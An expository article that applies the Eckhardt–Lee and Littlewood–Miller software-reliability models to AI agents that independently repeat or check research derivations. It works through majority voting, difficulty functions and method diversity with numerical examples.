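# Why independent derivations fail together on hard questions: the Eckhardt–Lee and Littlewood–Miller models applied to AI research

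## Repeating a derivation to catch errors

Two probability models from software reliability research describe how separate attempts at the same task fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) set out one in a NASA memorandum, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, and Littlewood and Miller published the other in 1989. Both models concern programs that separate teams write to the same specification, and start from the observation that some inputs are harder to handle than others. The models now have a new use, because research groups have AI agents repeat or check each other's work and often treat agreement between the agents as a reason to believe the result.

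Suppose a laboratory needs the size of a correction term in a physical theory before it commits a year of detector time to looking for the effect. It asks three AI agents, which are language models connected to tools and run in a loop. Each agent works in its own session and cannot see what the others write. All three return the same value. Nobody has the weeks needed to check the algebra by hand, so the laboratory must decide whether three matching answers are enough to rely on the value. It would also like to know the risk that the value is wrong, since one in a thousand and one in ten call for different decisions.

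Each of the three attempts is a *derivation*, which is a complete attempt by an agent or a person to answer a research question without seeing the other attempts.

### Fresh agents as checkers

Research systems built in 2026 already contain checks of roughly this kind. *Solver Agent* (Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno, 2026) describes a system for calculations in mathematics and theoretical physics, which its developers used on problems in string theory. One language model organises the solution and writes its assumptions, derivations and conclusions into a permanent record, and specialised sub-agents add their computations. Separate verifier agents then read that record. A verifier that reviews a single step receives only that step and the earlier entries it rests on. It is instructed to restate the claim in its own terms and then, where feasible, derive the result again by another route,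 or else test it on special cases. If it rejects the step, the main model has to replace it and redo whatever depended on it. Another verifier reviews the whole record before the system releases an answer. Morgensztern and colleagues do not claim that these checks guarantee a correct result, and they concede that a review can miss a defect just as the original derivation did.

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) used a simpler arrangement. They set off-the-shelf coding agents to work on five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, supplied no scientific ideas, and required an agent with no memory of the work to review every result. They also had one company's model check work done with another company's model. Within weeks the agents had written 22 complete paper drafts and notes for many more, and Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that a full human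 review would take them months. The work they have not yet read has been checked only through the agents' reviews and the formal proofs.

*Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) also recommends this practice, advising that verification be done by subagents that have not seen the first agent's reasoning, and with a different model.

A checker like these is not quite a second derivation, because it usually sees the claim it is checking. In Solver Agent, the main model also selects which individual steps to send for review, so a flawed step that it does not select gets no separate check until the final reading. The laboratory's three agents are closer to separate derivations, because none of them has access to what the others found. Both arrangements keep agents apart because an agent that reads a flawed argument may repeat its mistake.

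### N-version programming

Software engineers have been trying separate repetition since the 1970s, when Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed *N-version programming*. N teams each write a *version* of the same program from a common requirements document, all N versions run in parallel on each input, and a vote picks the output. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, lists railway interlocking, Airbus flight controls and reactor protection among the applications of N-version programming.

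N-version programming was modeled on N-modular redundancy in hardware, where a machine carries N copies of a component and takes the output that most of them give. The theory of such machines is two decades older than N-version programming. Von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956) showed how to build a reliable automaton from unreliable parts. One of its methods replaced each line in the machine with a bundle of lines and read off the value that nearly all of them carried.

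Running identical copies protects against hardware failures because circuits mostly fail by wearing out. Eckhardt and Lee explain that hardware designers assumed their components shared no design faults and wore out independently, so they could multiply the failure probabilities. Software does not wear out. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that software failures always come from design faults, and that a program that has failed on a particular input will keep failing on it until someone fixes the fault. Three copies of one program would therefore fail on the same inputs, and taking a vote among them would change nothing. N-version programming instead uses different versions, written by teams working separately in the hope that they will make different mistakes.

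A language model's output usually involves random sampling, so unlike an ordinary program, the same model can answer a question correctly in one session and wrongly in the next. Running one agent three times is therefore more useful than running one program three times. But the three sessions are less independent than three teams would be, because they all draw on the same training.

### From programs to research questions

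When the models are applied to research, a version corresponds to a derivation, an *input* (which much of the literature calls a "demand") to a question, and the specification to the wording of the question as the agents receive it. Littlewood and colleagues call the set of everything a program may have to handle the "demand space", and the probabilities with which the demands arise the "demand profile". Eckhardt and Lee call those probabilities the *usage distribution*, Q. For a laboratory, Q describes how often each question comes up, and so how much each one counts in an average over all of them.

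The match between software and research is loose in several places. A flight-control program handles inputs for years, so its failure probability is a frequency that one could in principle count. A research question usually comes up once. Giving an agent a one in ten chance of getting it wrong therefore means treating the question as a draw from a wider set of similar questions, which somebody has to choose. The laboratory also wants to know whether its own correction term is right and has little interest in the average over that set.

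A software team writes a program once and runs it on every input, whereas an agent begins a new derivation for each question. This difference arguably makes the models fit research better than software. Eckhardt and Lee calculate averages over all the versions that a population of programmers might write, and an operator with three particular programs may do better or worse than that average for as long as the programs stay in service. A laboratory that starts new derivations for every question samples anew each time, so its record should approach the average over many questions.

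The most serious mismatch is that the laboratory has no answer key. Experimenters who study multi-version software can compare each output with a reference program that they trust. Mathematicians can sometimes do better, because a proof assistant such as Lean checks formal proofs mechanically. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) reports that physics has nothing comparable, and describes the correctness of a physics analysis as probabilistic, domain-specific and often possible to assess only in hindsight. The laboratory therefore cannot check the three agents' answers directly and has to rely on whether they agree. Even establishing agreement can take some judgement, since two derivations that use different conventions may end in equivalent expressions that look different.

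### What failure independence would buy

Suppose that each derivation has a probability of 0.1 of ending in a wrong answer, and that the failures are statistically unrelated. The probabilities then multiply. Two derivations both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1 time in 100. A *majority vote* among three, which accepts the answer that more than half of them give, can fail when exactly two derivations are wrong or when all three are:

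3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

That is 2.8 times in 100, against 10 in 100 for a single derivation.

Three derivations do worse than two because a pair can give no answer. The pair misleads the laboratory only if both derivations are wrong, and it gives no answer in the 18 cases in 100 where exactly one is wrong. Bishop describes the engineering equivalent, a fail-safe pair, which is common in shutdown systems. If the two channels disagree, the system takes the safe action, such as shutting down a reactor. A laboratory can hold off and look for the error. Bishop's table applies the same arithmetic to the chance that a program has no faults. Where that chance is 0.9 for each program, a triple masks its faults with probability 0.97 and a fail-safe pair is safe with probability 0.99.

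The probability of failure falls quickly as the group grows. In the table, a single derivation still fails with probability 0.1. The middle column is for a *1-out-of-n system*, which needs only one correct version and so fails only if all n versions fail.

| Number of derivations | Probability that all fail | Probability that a majority fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.028 |
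| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0086 |
| 7 | 0.0000001 | 0.0027 |

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) credits Avizienis with the general rule that if failures are independent and each is unlikely, the probability that a majority fails drops exponentially as the number of versions, N, grows.

The laboratory is in a better position than the table suggests, because its three agents were unanimous. All three derivations are right with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 and all three are wrong with probability 0.001. Even if three wrong answers always matched, a unanimous answer would be wrong only 0.001 / 0.730 of the time, or about once in 730. A long calculation can produce many different wrong answers, so under these assumptions the actual error rate would be lower, and most laboratories would rely on the result.

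Some researchers use this arithmetic as a yardstick without claiming that it holds. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) takes sets of programs that language models have written for the same problem and simulates majority votes among three or five of them. It then measures "redundancy effectiveness", the share of the gain expected under independent failures that the vote delivers. In the example above, the failure probability would fall from 0.1 to 0.028 if failures were independent. If a vote lowered it only to 0.064, the redundancy effectiveness would be one half. The measurement is possible because code comes with tests that show which programs are wrong, but the laboratory has no such tests for its correction term.

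### Two meanings of "independent"

All of these figures depend on multiplying probabilities, which is usually justified by saying that the derivations were independent. This can mean two things. *Independent development* means that the versions or derivations were produced separately, without communication, so that on any fixed question, the failure of one doesn't change the probability that another fails. *Failure independence* means that, for a question drawn at random, the probability that two derivations both fail equals the product of their separate failure probabilities.

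A laboratory can arrange independent development by putting the agents in separate sessions, but this does not guarantee that their failures are independent. Bishop calls failure independence a "much stronger assumption" than the belief that teams who work apart will tend to produce different faults. Eckhardt and Lee likewise state that independence in their model refers only to how the versions are selected and does not imply that they fail independently.

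They illustrate the difference with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another condition each lands tails with probability 0.6. Somebody picks one of the conditions at random, with equal chances, and tosses both coins under it. Neither coin affects the other. Taken alone, each coin lands tails half of the time, since 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, and multiplying would give 0.25 for two tails. The correct calculation goes through the conditions one at a time:

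0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26

The extra 0.01 arises because the result of one coin is evidence about the condition. If the first coin lands tails, the probability that the 0.6 condition is in force rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The chance of tails on the second coin is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The first coin lands tails half of the time, so the chance that both land tails is 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.26, as before.

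The difference of 0.01 is small, but it grows as the probabilities of tails under the two conditions move further apart. If they are 0.1 and 0.9, each coin still lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.41.

In the coin analogy, the coins are derivations, the condition is the question, and tails is failure. Two agents who never communicate still face the same question, and if it is hard, both are more likely to get it wrong. The calculation is the same whether the difficulty comes from intricate algebra or from a misconception that every agent picked up in training. Eckhardt and Lee's model rests on the *difficulty function*, which assigns each question its own probability of failure.

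Early evidence suggests that this problem occurs in practice. When Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written programs in 1986, they rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a panel of nine language-model judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) finds that AI research systems that aggregate several agents' verdicts often lack evidence that agreement reflects correctness rather than shared bias.

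The laboratory has arranged for the derivations to be developed independently, but the figure of one in 730 requires them to fail independently. The laboratory's decision therefore depends on whether independent development makes failures independent. If it does not, the laboratory needs to know how much of the protection remains on a question as hard as its own, and whether a fourth derivation would add more than the same effort spent on a different kind of check.

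## The Eckhardt–Lee model: questions that differ in difficulty

Separately written programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard for the people who write them. Eckhardt and Lee proved this even while assuming that the teams don't influence each other and the voting mechanism never malfunctions, both of which favor using multiple versions. Other researchers had tried to fix the hardware formula by adding a single "correlation" factor. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one number could capture how versions fail together, because the chance of a shared error probably changes from input to input, so they gave each input its own failure probability.

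### Drawing a version and drawing an input

A finished program gives either a correct or an incorrect output on any input x. The function v(x) equals 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it succeeds. Inputs arrive at random according to the usage distribution Q, so the program's failure probability is the total probability that Q assigns to the inputs where v(x) = 1.

Before a team writes a program, nobody knows which inputs it will fail on. The model treats writing the program as a random draw from the population of programs that teams might write to the same specification. Eckhardt and Lee allow this population to come from either a real group of programmers or a hypothetical large number of repetitions of the same project. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that this idea is unusual, since nobody could list all possible programs or say how likely each one is. The idea is more natural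 for AI agents, where the population is every derivation an agent might produce from the same instructions and tools, and each new session draws one.

The difficulty function θ(x) is the proportion of the population that fails on input x. Eckhardt and Lee called it the "intensity of coincident errors". Littlewood and Miller introduced the name "difficulty function", according to Salako's doctoral thesis, *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software* (2012), which rebuilds both models in more detail than the original papers.

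The model therefore contains two random draws, one of a version and one of an input. If X stands for an input drawn at random and E for an average weighted by Q, the probability that a randomly drawn version fails on a randomly drawn input is

P(one version fails) = E[θ(X)] = the sum over all x of Q(x) × θ(x)

### Why two versions fail together

Suppose two teams each write a version without any contact. In the model, these are two independent draws from the same population. On a fixed input x, each version fails with probability θ(x), and the failure of one doesn't change the probability that the other fails. So the probabilities multiply, and both versions fail with probability θ(x)².

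Over inputs drawn at random, the probability that both fail is the average of θ(x)², or E[θ²]. The independence formula uses (E[θ])², which is the square of the average. To see how the two differ, write μ for E[θ], the failure probability of a single version. The variance of θ is its average squared distance from μ:

Var(θ) = E[(θ − μ)²] = E[θ²] − 2μE[θ] + μ² = E[θ²] − μ²

Rearranging gives the main result of the model:

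P(both fail) = E[θ²] = μ² + Var(θ)

A variance cannot be negative, so multiplying the two failure probabilities gives either the right answer or one that is too low. For the two coins, μ is 0.5 and the probability of tails in each condition differs from it by 0.1, so the variance is 0.1² = 0.01, which is the extra probability of two tails.

The proof relies only on the two draws. The result holds even if the teams never talk, use different textbooks, make different mistakes and produce completely different wrong outputs.

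### An example with five inputs

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the model with a contrived case with only five possible inputs and four possible programs. For each program, the table gives the inputs on which it fails and the probability that a team writes it. The last column follows from the usage distribution in the next table.

| Program | Probability that a team writes it | Inputs on which it fails | Its own failure probability |
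|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 2 and 4 | 0.0055 |
| B | 0.2 | 3 and 4 | 0.0085 |
| C | 0.4 | 3 and 4 | 0.0085 |
| D | 0.3 | 5 | 0.0005 |

The difficulty of an input is the total probability of the programs that fail on it. For instance, programs B and C fail on input 3, so its difficulty is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6.

| Input | Q(x) | θ(x) | Q(x) × θ(x) | Q(x) × θ(x)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
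| 2 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.6 | 0.0024 | 0.00144 |
| 4 | 0.0045 | 0.7 | 0.00315 | 0.002205 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | 0.3 | 0.00015 | 0.000045 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.0058 | 0.0037 |

A single version fails with probability 0.0058, and two versions fail together with probability 0.0037. If failures were independent, the probability of both failing would be 0.0058² = 0.0000336, which is too low by a factor of 110. Adding the second version removes about 36% of the failures, rather than the more than 99% expected under independence.

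This example has only four programs to choose from, so two teams write the same one 30% of the time, which is slightly odd. But the calculation uses only Q and θ, so a population of a million different programs with the same five difficulties would also give 0.0037.

### One failure is evidence that the input is hard

As with the coins, the first result is evidence about the conditions. Dividing the probability that both versions fail by the probability that one fails gives the chance of a second failure after a first:

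P(second fails, given that the first fails) = μ + Var(θ)/μ

In the example, the second version has a 0.0058 chance of failing. If the first version is known to have failed, that chance rises to 0.0037/0.0058, or about 0.64.

The first failure raises the chance so much because it rules out input 1 and makes inputs 3 and 4 very likely. Those two inputs make up less than 1% of use, but they account for 0.00555 of the 0.0058, so after one failure there is a 96% chance that the input was one of them. Most programs fail on each of them. Littlewood and colleagues give the general result that seeing a version fail shifts the whole distribution of difficulty upwards.

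The figure of one in 730 for the laboratory with three matching values depends on every question having a failure probability of 0.1. Suppose instead that 80% of the laboratory's questions have a difficulty of 0.025 and 20% have a difficulty of 0.4. A single derivation still fails with probability 0.8 × 0.025 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.1. But all three now fail with probability 0.0128 instead of 0.001, nearly always on the harder questions, and all three succeed with probability 0.785. If wrong answers always match, a unanimous answer is wrong about once in 62 times. The agents' overall error rate is the same in both cases, so the laboratory could not use it to tell which case it is in.

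### Failures are independent only if difficulty is constant

The variance is zero only when θ(x) is the same for every input that can occur. Eckhardt and Lee show that constant difficulty is necessary and sufficient for versions to fail independently on average, but they consider it unreasonable to expect in most applications. They also observe that anyone who uses the independence formula implicitly assumes constant difficulty, because replacing θ(x) with the average difficulty on every input turns their formula into the hardware formula.

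Eckhardt and Lee warn that independence can be a poor approximation even when programs are very good, because the departure from independence depends on the variance of difficulty across inputs, not its average level. If each input causes 60% of versions to fail, the versions are terrible, but they fail independently. Now suppose that no version ever fails on 99% of inputs and that 1% of versions fail on each of the rest. These programs are excellent, with an average failure probability of 0.0001, yet two of them fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01² = 0.000001, which is 100 times the 0.00000001 expected under independence.

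The factor of 100 comes from how concentrated the failures are. If two versions have the same chance of failing on every input in a fraction w of use, and never fail elsewhere, they fail together 1/w times as often as independence predicts, whatever that chance is. Improving programs until only a few inputs still cause failures therefore makes joint failures rarer but the independence formula less accurate.

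A second version can still help. θ(x) is at most 1, so θ(x)² is never larger than θ(x), and a system that fails only when both versions fail is never worse on average than a single version. Littlewood and colleagues stress that the result undermines a particular argument about reliability. An engineer cannot take two programs that each fail once in a thousand demands and claim that the pair fails once in a million, but has to measure the pair's failure rate directly.

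### Majority voting

Voting is less forgiving than a 1-out-of-n system, since it can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Suppose N versions vote, where N is odd, and the system fails when at least m = (N + 1)/2 of them fail. On an input with difficulty θ, the number of failing versions follows the binomial distribution, so the system fails with probability

h(θ; N) = the sum, for k from m to N, of C(N, k) × θᵏ × (1 − θ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

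where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k versions out of N. Eckhardt and Lee average this over inputs to get the system's failure probability:

P(majority of N fails) = the sum over all x of Q(x) × h(θ(x); N)

For three versions, h(θ; 3) is 3θ² − 2θ³. A vote among three therefore changes the failure probability on an input by

h(θ; 3) − θ = θ(1 − θ)(2θ − 1)

This difference is negative when θ is below 1/2 and positive when it is above. The vote fails with probability 0.352 on an input with difficulty 0.4, an improvement of 0.048, and with probability 0.648 on an input with difficulty 0.6, which is worse by the same amount. Eckhardt and Lee prove that this symmetry around 1/2 holds for every odd N. Voting changes nothing at difficulties of 0 and 1, because the versions all agree.

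In the example with five inputs, voting helps on inputs 2 and 5 and hurts on inputs 3 and 4. The harm outweighs the benefit because inputs 3 and 4 come up more often. Extending the example to larger groups gives the following failure probabilities.

| Number of versions | Majority fails | Majority fails, if failures were independent | All versions fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0058 | 0.0058 | 0.0058 |
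| 3 | 0.00626 | 0.0001 | 0.00242 |
| 5 | 0.00659 | 0.000002 | 0.00107 |
| Very many | 0.0085 | 0 | 0 |

A vote among three versions is less reliable than a single version, and adding more voters makes it worse. The last column keeps improving because at least some programs succeed on every input. A reactor protection system can use this, since one working channel is enough to trigger a shutdown. But a laboratory with three conflicting values would need a way to recognise the correct one.

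The value of 0.0085 in the last row comes from the law of large numbers. As N grows, the share of failing versions on an input settles at θ(x). The majority then almost certainly fails if θ(x) is above 1/2 and almost certainly succeeds if it is below, and at exactly 1/2 either outcome is equally likely. With a very large number of versions, the failure probability therefore approaches

(weight of inputs with θ(x) above 1/2) + ½ × (weight of inputs with θ(x) exactly 1/2)

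In the example, inputs 3 and 4 have difficulties above 1/2, and their weights add up to 0.004 + 0.0045 = 0.0085. Most programs fail on these inputs, so a system that takes a majority vote nearly always fails on them.

### When a vote is sure to help

Eckhardt and Lee show that when questions differ in difficulty, voting can make a system worse even if the average failure probability is below 1/2. In the example, the average is 0.0058 and voting still makes the system worse. If failures were independent, an average below 1/2 would guarantee that a vote among three or more versions beats a single version and that more voters are always better.

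Their replacement condition compares each range of difficulties below 1/2 with its mirror image above 1/2, such as 0.3 to 0.4 with 0.6 to 0.7. If the lower range always has at least as much weight under Q as its mirror image, then for any odd N, a majority of N versions fails no more often on average than one version. Because h is symmetric, voting raises the probability of failure at difficulty 0.7 by as much as it lowers it at 0.3, so the average doesn't rise if inputs of difficulty 0.3 are at least as common. The condition holds whenever no input has a difficulty above 1/2.

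The example with five inputs breaks this condition twice. Difficulty 0.7 has more weight than difficulty 0.3 (0.0045 against 0.0005), and difficulty 0.6 has more than difficulty 0.4 (0.004 against 0). Input 1 accounts for 99% of use, but that doesn't offset the problem, because every program already handles input 1 correctly and voting can't improve the result. A laboratory therefore learns little about whether voting helps from how its agents perform on easy questions.

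The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Some populations don't meet it and still do better with a vote than without one, at least for some values of N.

### The numerical cases of 1985

Eckhardt and Lee had hardly any data on how difficulty varies in real software, so they chose several possible distributions and calculated the results of each. These cases show how the system can behave, but they are not estimates for any actual program.

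Eckhardt and Lee thought the most reasonable case to expect was a large majority of easy inputs and a thin tail of harder ones. On 98.98% of inputs, no program in the population fails. The difficulties of the rest run from 0.01 to 0.10, and each step up has half the weight of the one before. A single version fails with probability 0.0002 on average. A vote among five versions lowers this by a factor of about 100, whereas the independence formula predicts a factor of more than 100,000. Bringing the failure probability below one in a billion takes 17 versions, whereas the formula predicts that five are enough. Every added pair of versions helps, because even the hardest input defeats only a tenth of the population, but it helps much less than a designer who assumes independence would expect.

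Another set of calculations makes the hardest inputs harder. In the first case, only 0.001% of inputs cause any failures, and 5% of programs fail on those. Nine versions are then needed to bring the failure probability under one in a billion. When the hardest inputs make 15% of programs fail, and 0.007% of inputs cause failures, 21 versions are needed. Under the independence formula, three versions would be enough in both cases, because a single version fails so rarely that squaring its failure probability is enough to meet the target.

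The remaining cases include inputs on which at least half of the population fails. In one case, voting beats a single version, but the failure probability never drops below 5 in a million, however many versions vote. In another, seven versions work best, though larger groups still do better than a single version.

Anyone used to hardware redundancy will find it strange that there is a best group size. A small invented example shows why there is one. Suppose 3% of questions have a difficulty of 0.2, 2% have a difficulty of 0.6, and no derivation fails on the rest. The probability that a majority fails is then as follows.

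| Number of derivations | Part from difficulty 0.2 | Part from difficulty 0.6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0060 | 0.0120 | 0.0180 |
| 3 | 0.0031 | 0.0130 | 0.0161 |
| 5 | 0.0017 | 0.0137 | 0.0154 |
| 7 | 0.0010 | 0.0142 | 0.0152 |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 0.0147 | 0.0153 |
| Very many | 0 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |

Voting among a few derivations removes most of the errors on the moderately hard questions. Once those errors are nearly gone, adding derivations mostly makes a wrong majority more likely on the questions of difficulty 0.6. With roughly forty derivations, the vote fails as often as a single derivation, and with more it fails more often. Eckhardt and Lee give a similar case, in which adding versions lowers the failure probability at first but eventually raises it towards a limit above that of a single version. They conclude that a designer may have to specify N before asking whether voting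 is worthwhile.

Eckhardt and Lee also consider a population in which every program is correct except on one class of inputs, where 60% of programs fail. Each added pair of versions then makes the system less reliable. They thought this case highly unlikely for software. The equivalent in research is a question that most derivations get wrong, and a laboratory may well encounter some.

### What difficulty includes

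Eckhardt and Lee's proof needs only that θ(x) varies, for any reason. For example, many programmers may get a piece of geometry wrong even though the specification states it clearly. The journal version of the memorandum, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software* (1985), describes θ(x) as the "propensity of programmers to introduce design faults" that make versions fail together. Later papers do not always describe the model accurately. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* presents it as an argument that programmers with similar training will misread specifications in the same way, because specifications are finite and sometimes ambiguous. That can happen, but Eckhardt and Lee neither assumed nor proved it.

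The factors Salako lists that can raise θ(x) include the problem's conceptual difficulty, the team's inexperience, the algorithm's complexity, poor tools, inadequate debugging and an ambiguous specification. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, correctly describes the idea in terms of inputs that are hard for everyone, and applies it to AI models that write software and AI models that look for flaws in it.

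Ambiguous specifications cause only some shared failures, so a laboratory can't prevent them all by wording its questions carefully. Better wording lowers θ(x) on questions that agents would otherwise misread, but it doesn't help when agents understand a question and then answer it with the same invalid approximation.

Difficulty also depends on both the population and the input. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a change in how teams develop programs changes the probability of each program, and so changes θ(x). A question might be hard for one AI model and easy for its successor, or hard for an agent without a computer algebra system and easy for an agent with one.

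### Assumptions and limits

The results are averages, so a particular set of versions can behave quite differently. In the example with five inputs, programs A and D share no failures, so a system that needs only one of them to be right never fails. Programs B and C fail on the same inputs, so pairing them is no better than using either alone. Eckhardt and Lee note that even when difficulty is constant across the whole population, two programs may never fail on the same input. This does not contradict their theorem, which describes the average over pairs and not each pair. Salako warns assessors not to apply the averages directly to a finished system.

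The model assumes a perfect voter, which always recognises when outputs agree and never breaks down. But Eckhardt and Lee count the system as having failed whenever most of its versions are wrong, even if the wrong outputs all differ and a comparison would expose the problem. They do this because a flight-control system has no safe state to fall back on while somebody investigates. A laboratory usually does, since it can postpone the experiment. The model's majority figures are therefore an upper limit on how often voting will mislead a laboratory. How far the true rate falls below this limit depends on how often wrong derivations arrive at the same wrong value, which the model does not include.

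In the model, each input is drawn independently from the same distribution Q. Research questions often arrive in related groups, and what a laboratory asks next depends on what it has just found, so an average over a fixed Q is at best a rough description of a research programme.

Perfect isolation is the assumption that critics have questioned most. Salako reports their objections that teams communicate indirectly, developers learn from the same books, and a project manager sends the same clarifications to everyone. Some of these influences don't affect the formula's validity. For instance, a misconception that every agent picked up in training raises θ(x) on the questions that involve it. An influence that varies between projects but affects every version within a project is a bigger problem, because the versions are then no longer independent draws.

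Suppose a physicist has a 5% chance of mistyping a sign when writing the question, and then gives the same text to every agent. Each derivation fails with probability 0.1 if the text is correct and with certainty if it is not, so on average a derivation fails with probability 0.145. If failures were independent, two derivations would fail together with probability 0.021. The actual probability is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, nearly three times as high. The formula holds again if each wording is treated as a separate question, but the laboratory doesn't know which wording it has sent. Another session with the same text would repeat any error in it, but having somebody else write out the question afresh for each agent would help.

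The model is also hard to use for prediction. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls it essentially conceptual, because its predictions depend on the variance of the difficulty, which is hard to estimate. To measure θ(x) for even one input, an engineer would need many separately written programs and a way to tell which were wrong. A laboratory can easily obtain many derivations, but it has no answer key to check them against.

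Finally, the model assumes that every version comes from the same population, so a question that is hard for one team is equally hard for the next. This assumption doesn't hold for a laboratory that takes two derivations from one agent and a third from a numerical simulation, because the simulation may fail on different questions. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* extends the model to versions produced by different methodologies.

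## The Littlewood–Miller model: methods that find different questions hard

Littlewood and Miller give each *methodology*, or way of producing versions, its own difficulty function. In software, a methodology is the set of constraints that a manager imposes on a team, such as a programming language or a testing regime. Littlewood and colleagues define it formally as a probability distribution over programs, so a program may be likely under one methodology and impossible under another. In research, a methodology might be a particular AI model, the same model with a computer algebra system, or a simulation. Deliberately using different methodologies for different versions is called *forced diversity*, and Airbus used it for the A320's flight control software. Littlewood and Miller also treat a methodology as a sequence of decisions, and show that teams that decide differently are likely to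 produce versions that behave differently.

### The covariance formula

Let θA(x) be the probability that a derivation by method A fails on question x, and θB(x) the same probability for method B. If the derivations are developed independently, both fail on question x with probability θA(x) × θB(x). For a question drawn at random, the probability that both fail is the average of this product, E[θAθB].

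Write μA and μB for the average failure probabilities of the two methods. The covariance of θA and θB is the average product of their distances from those averages:

Cov(θA, θB) = E[(θA − μA)(θB − μB)] = E[θAθB] − μAμB

Rearranging gives the main formula of the model:

P(both fail) = μAμB + Cov(θA, θB)

If A and B have the same difficulty function, the covariance is the variance of θ and the formula becomes Eckhardt and Lee's. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, which happens when the questions that are unusually hard for A tend to be unusually easy for B. The two methods then fail together less often than if their failures were independent. If, for every question, at least one of the methods is certain to succeed, they never fail together, even if each often fails alone.

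It is not clear how often this happens in practice. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation for Knight and Leveson's programs and a negative one for an experiment in which researchers had planted errors in programs. Littlewood and colleagues called the negative case "rather a contrived one" and saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. Calculating the negative correlation had required 13 programs written by one method and 29 by the other, far more than an ordinary project would have.

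### An example with two methods

Suppose a laboratory's questions are of three kinds. Method A is weak on the first kind, method B is weak on the second, and both are weak on the third. The last two columns give each kind's contribution to the probability that both derivations in a pair fail.

| Share of questions | θA | θB | Two A derivations both fail | A and B both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
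| 40% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.144 | 0.024 |
| 40% | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.004 | 0.024 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.128 | 0.128 |
| Total | | | 0.276 | 0.176 |

Each method fails on 44% of questions, so if failures were independent, two derivations would both fail with probability 0.44² = 0.194. Two A derivations fail together more often than that. A mixed pair fails together less often, with probability 0.176, so the covariance is about −0.018.

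The improvement comes entirely from the first kind of question. On the second kind, the mixed pair does slightly worse than two A derivations because B is weaker than A on these questions. Together, these two kinds contribute 0.148 to the joint failure rate of two A derivations and only 0.048 to that of the mixed pair. The third kind contributes 0.128 either way, so even with a negative covariance, B gives no more protection on these questions than a second A would. They account for 46% of joint failures when both derivations use A and 73% when the laboratory mixes the methods.

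Mixing methods also makes disagreement more common. For any pair,

P(both right) = 1 − μA − μB + P(both fail)

If the individual error rates stay the same, any fall in joint failures therefore brings an equal fall in joint successes. In the example, replacing two A derivations with a mixed pair lowers the probability that both are right from 0.396 to 0.296 and raises the probability that exactly one is right from 0.328 to 0.528. If wrong answers always match, an answer the pair agrees on is wrong 41% of the time with two A derivations and 37% with a mixed pair. The laboratory gets many more warnings of an error, but only slightly more reason to trust the derivations when they agree.

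### The duality between inputs and programs

Littlewood and Miller also found that choosing an input and choosing a program play symmetrical roles in the model. A table can show this, with a row for each possible program, a column for each possible input, a 1 where the program fails on the input, and a 0 elsewhere. The average of a column, weighted by how likely each program is, is the difficulty θ(x) of input x. The average of a row, weighted by the usage distribution Q, is the failure probability φ(π) of program π. Averaging θ over inputs or φ over programs, with the same weights, gives the same value, μ.

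This symmetry means that a result about two programs on one input has a counterpart about one program on two inputs:

P(two programs both fail on one input) = μ² + Var(θ)

P(one program fails on two inputs) = μ² + Var(φ)

The second formula assumes that the two inputs are drawn independently. In the earlier example with five inputs and four programs, a single program fails on two inputs with probability 0.0000465, a little above the 0.0000336 expected under independence and far below the 0.0037 for two programs on one input. After a first failure, the chance that the same program fails on the next input rises from 0.0058 to 0.008, while the chance that another program fails on the same input is 0.64. So a failure in that example is strong evidence that the input is hard but only weak evidence that the program is bad.

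Littlewood (1996) applies the duality to hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*. Components, such as the pumps in an emergency cooling system, replace programs, and operating environments replace inputs. A pump may fail today in conditions where it worked yesterday, so the entries in the table become probabilities between 0 and 1, but the results still hold. This version suits AI agents better than the original because their performance also varies from one session to the next.

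The second formula matters to a laboratory that uses the same tool for many questions. If a simulation code turns out to have given a wrong answer, the laboratory has reason to doubt the code's other answers, including those to questions that are not especially hard.

### Does a second method always help?

Forced diversity comes with a guarantee, which follows from the fact that a square cannot be negative. On any question,

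(θA − θB)² ≥ 0, so θAθB ≤ (θA² + θB²)/2

Averaged over questions, a mixed pair (AB) fails together no more often than AA and BB pairs do on average. If the laboratory has no reason to prefer AA to BB, it should therefore use AB. Littlewood and Miller proved this result, and Littlewood calls this condition "indifference" between the two unmixed systems.

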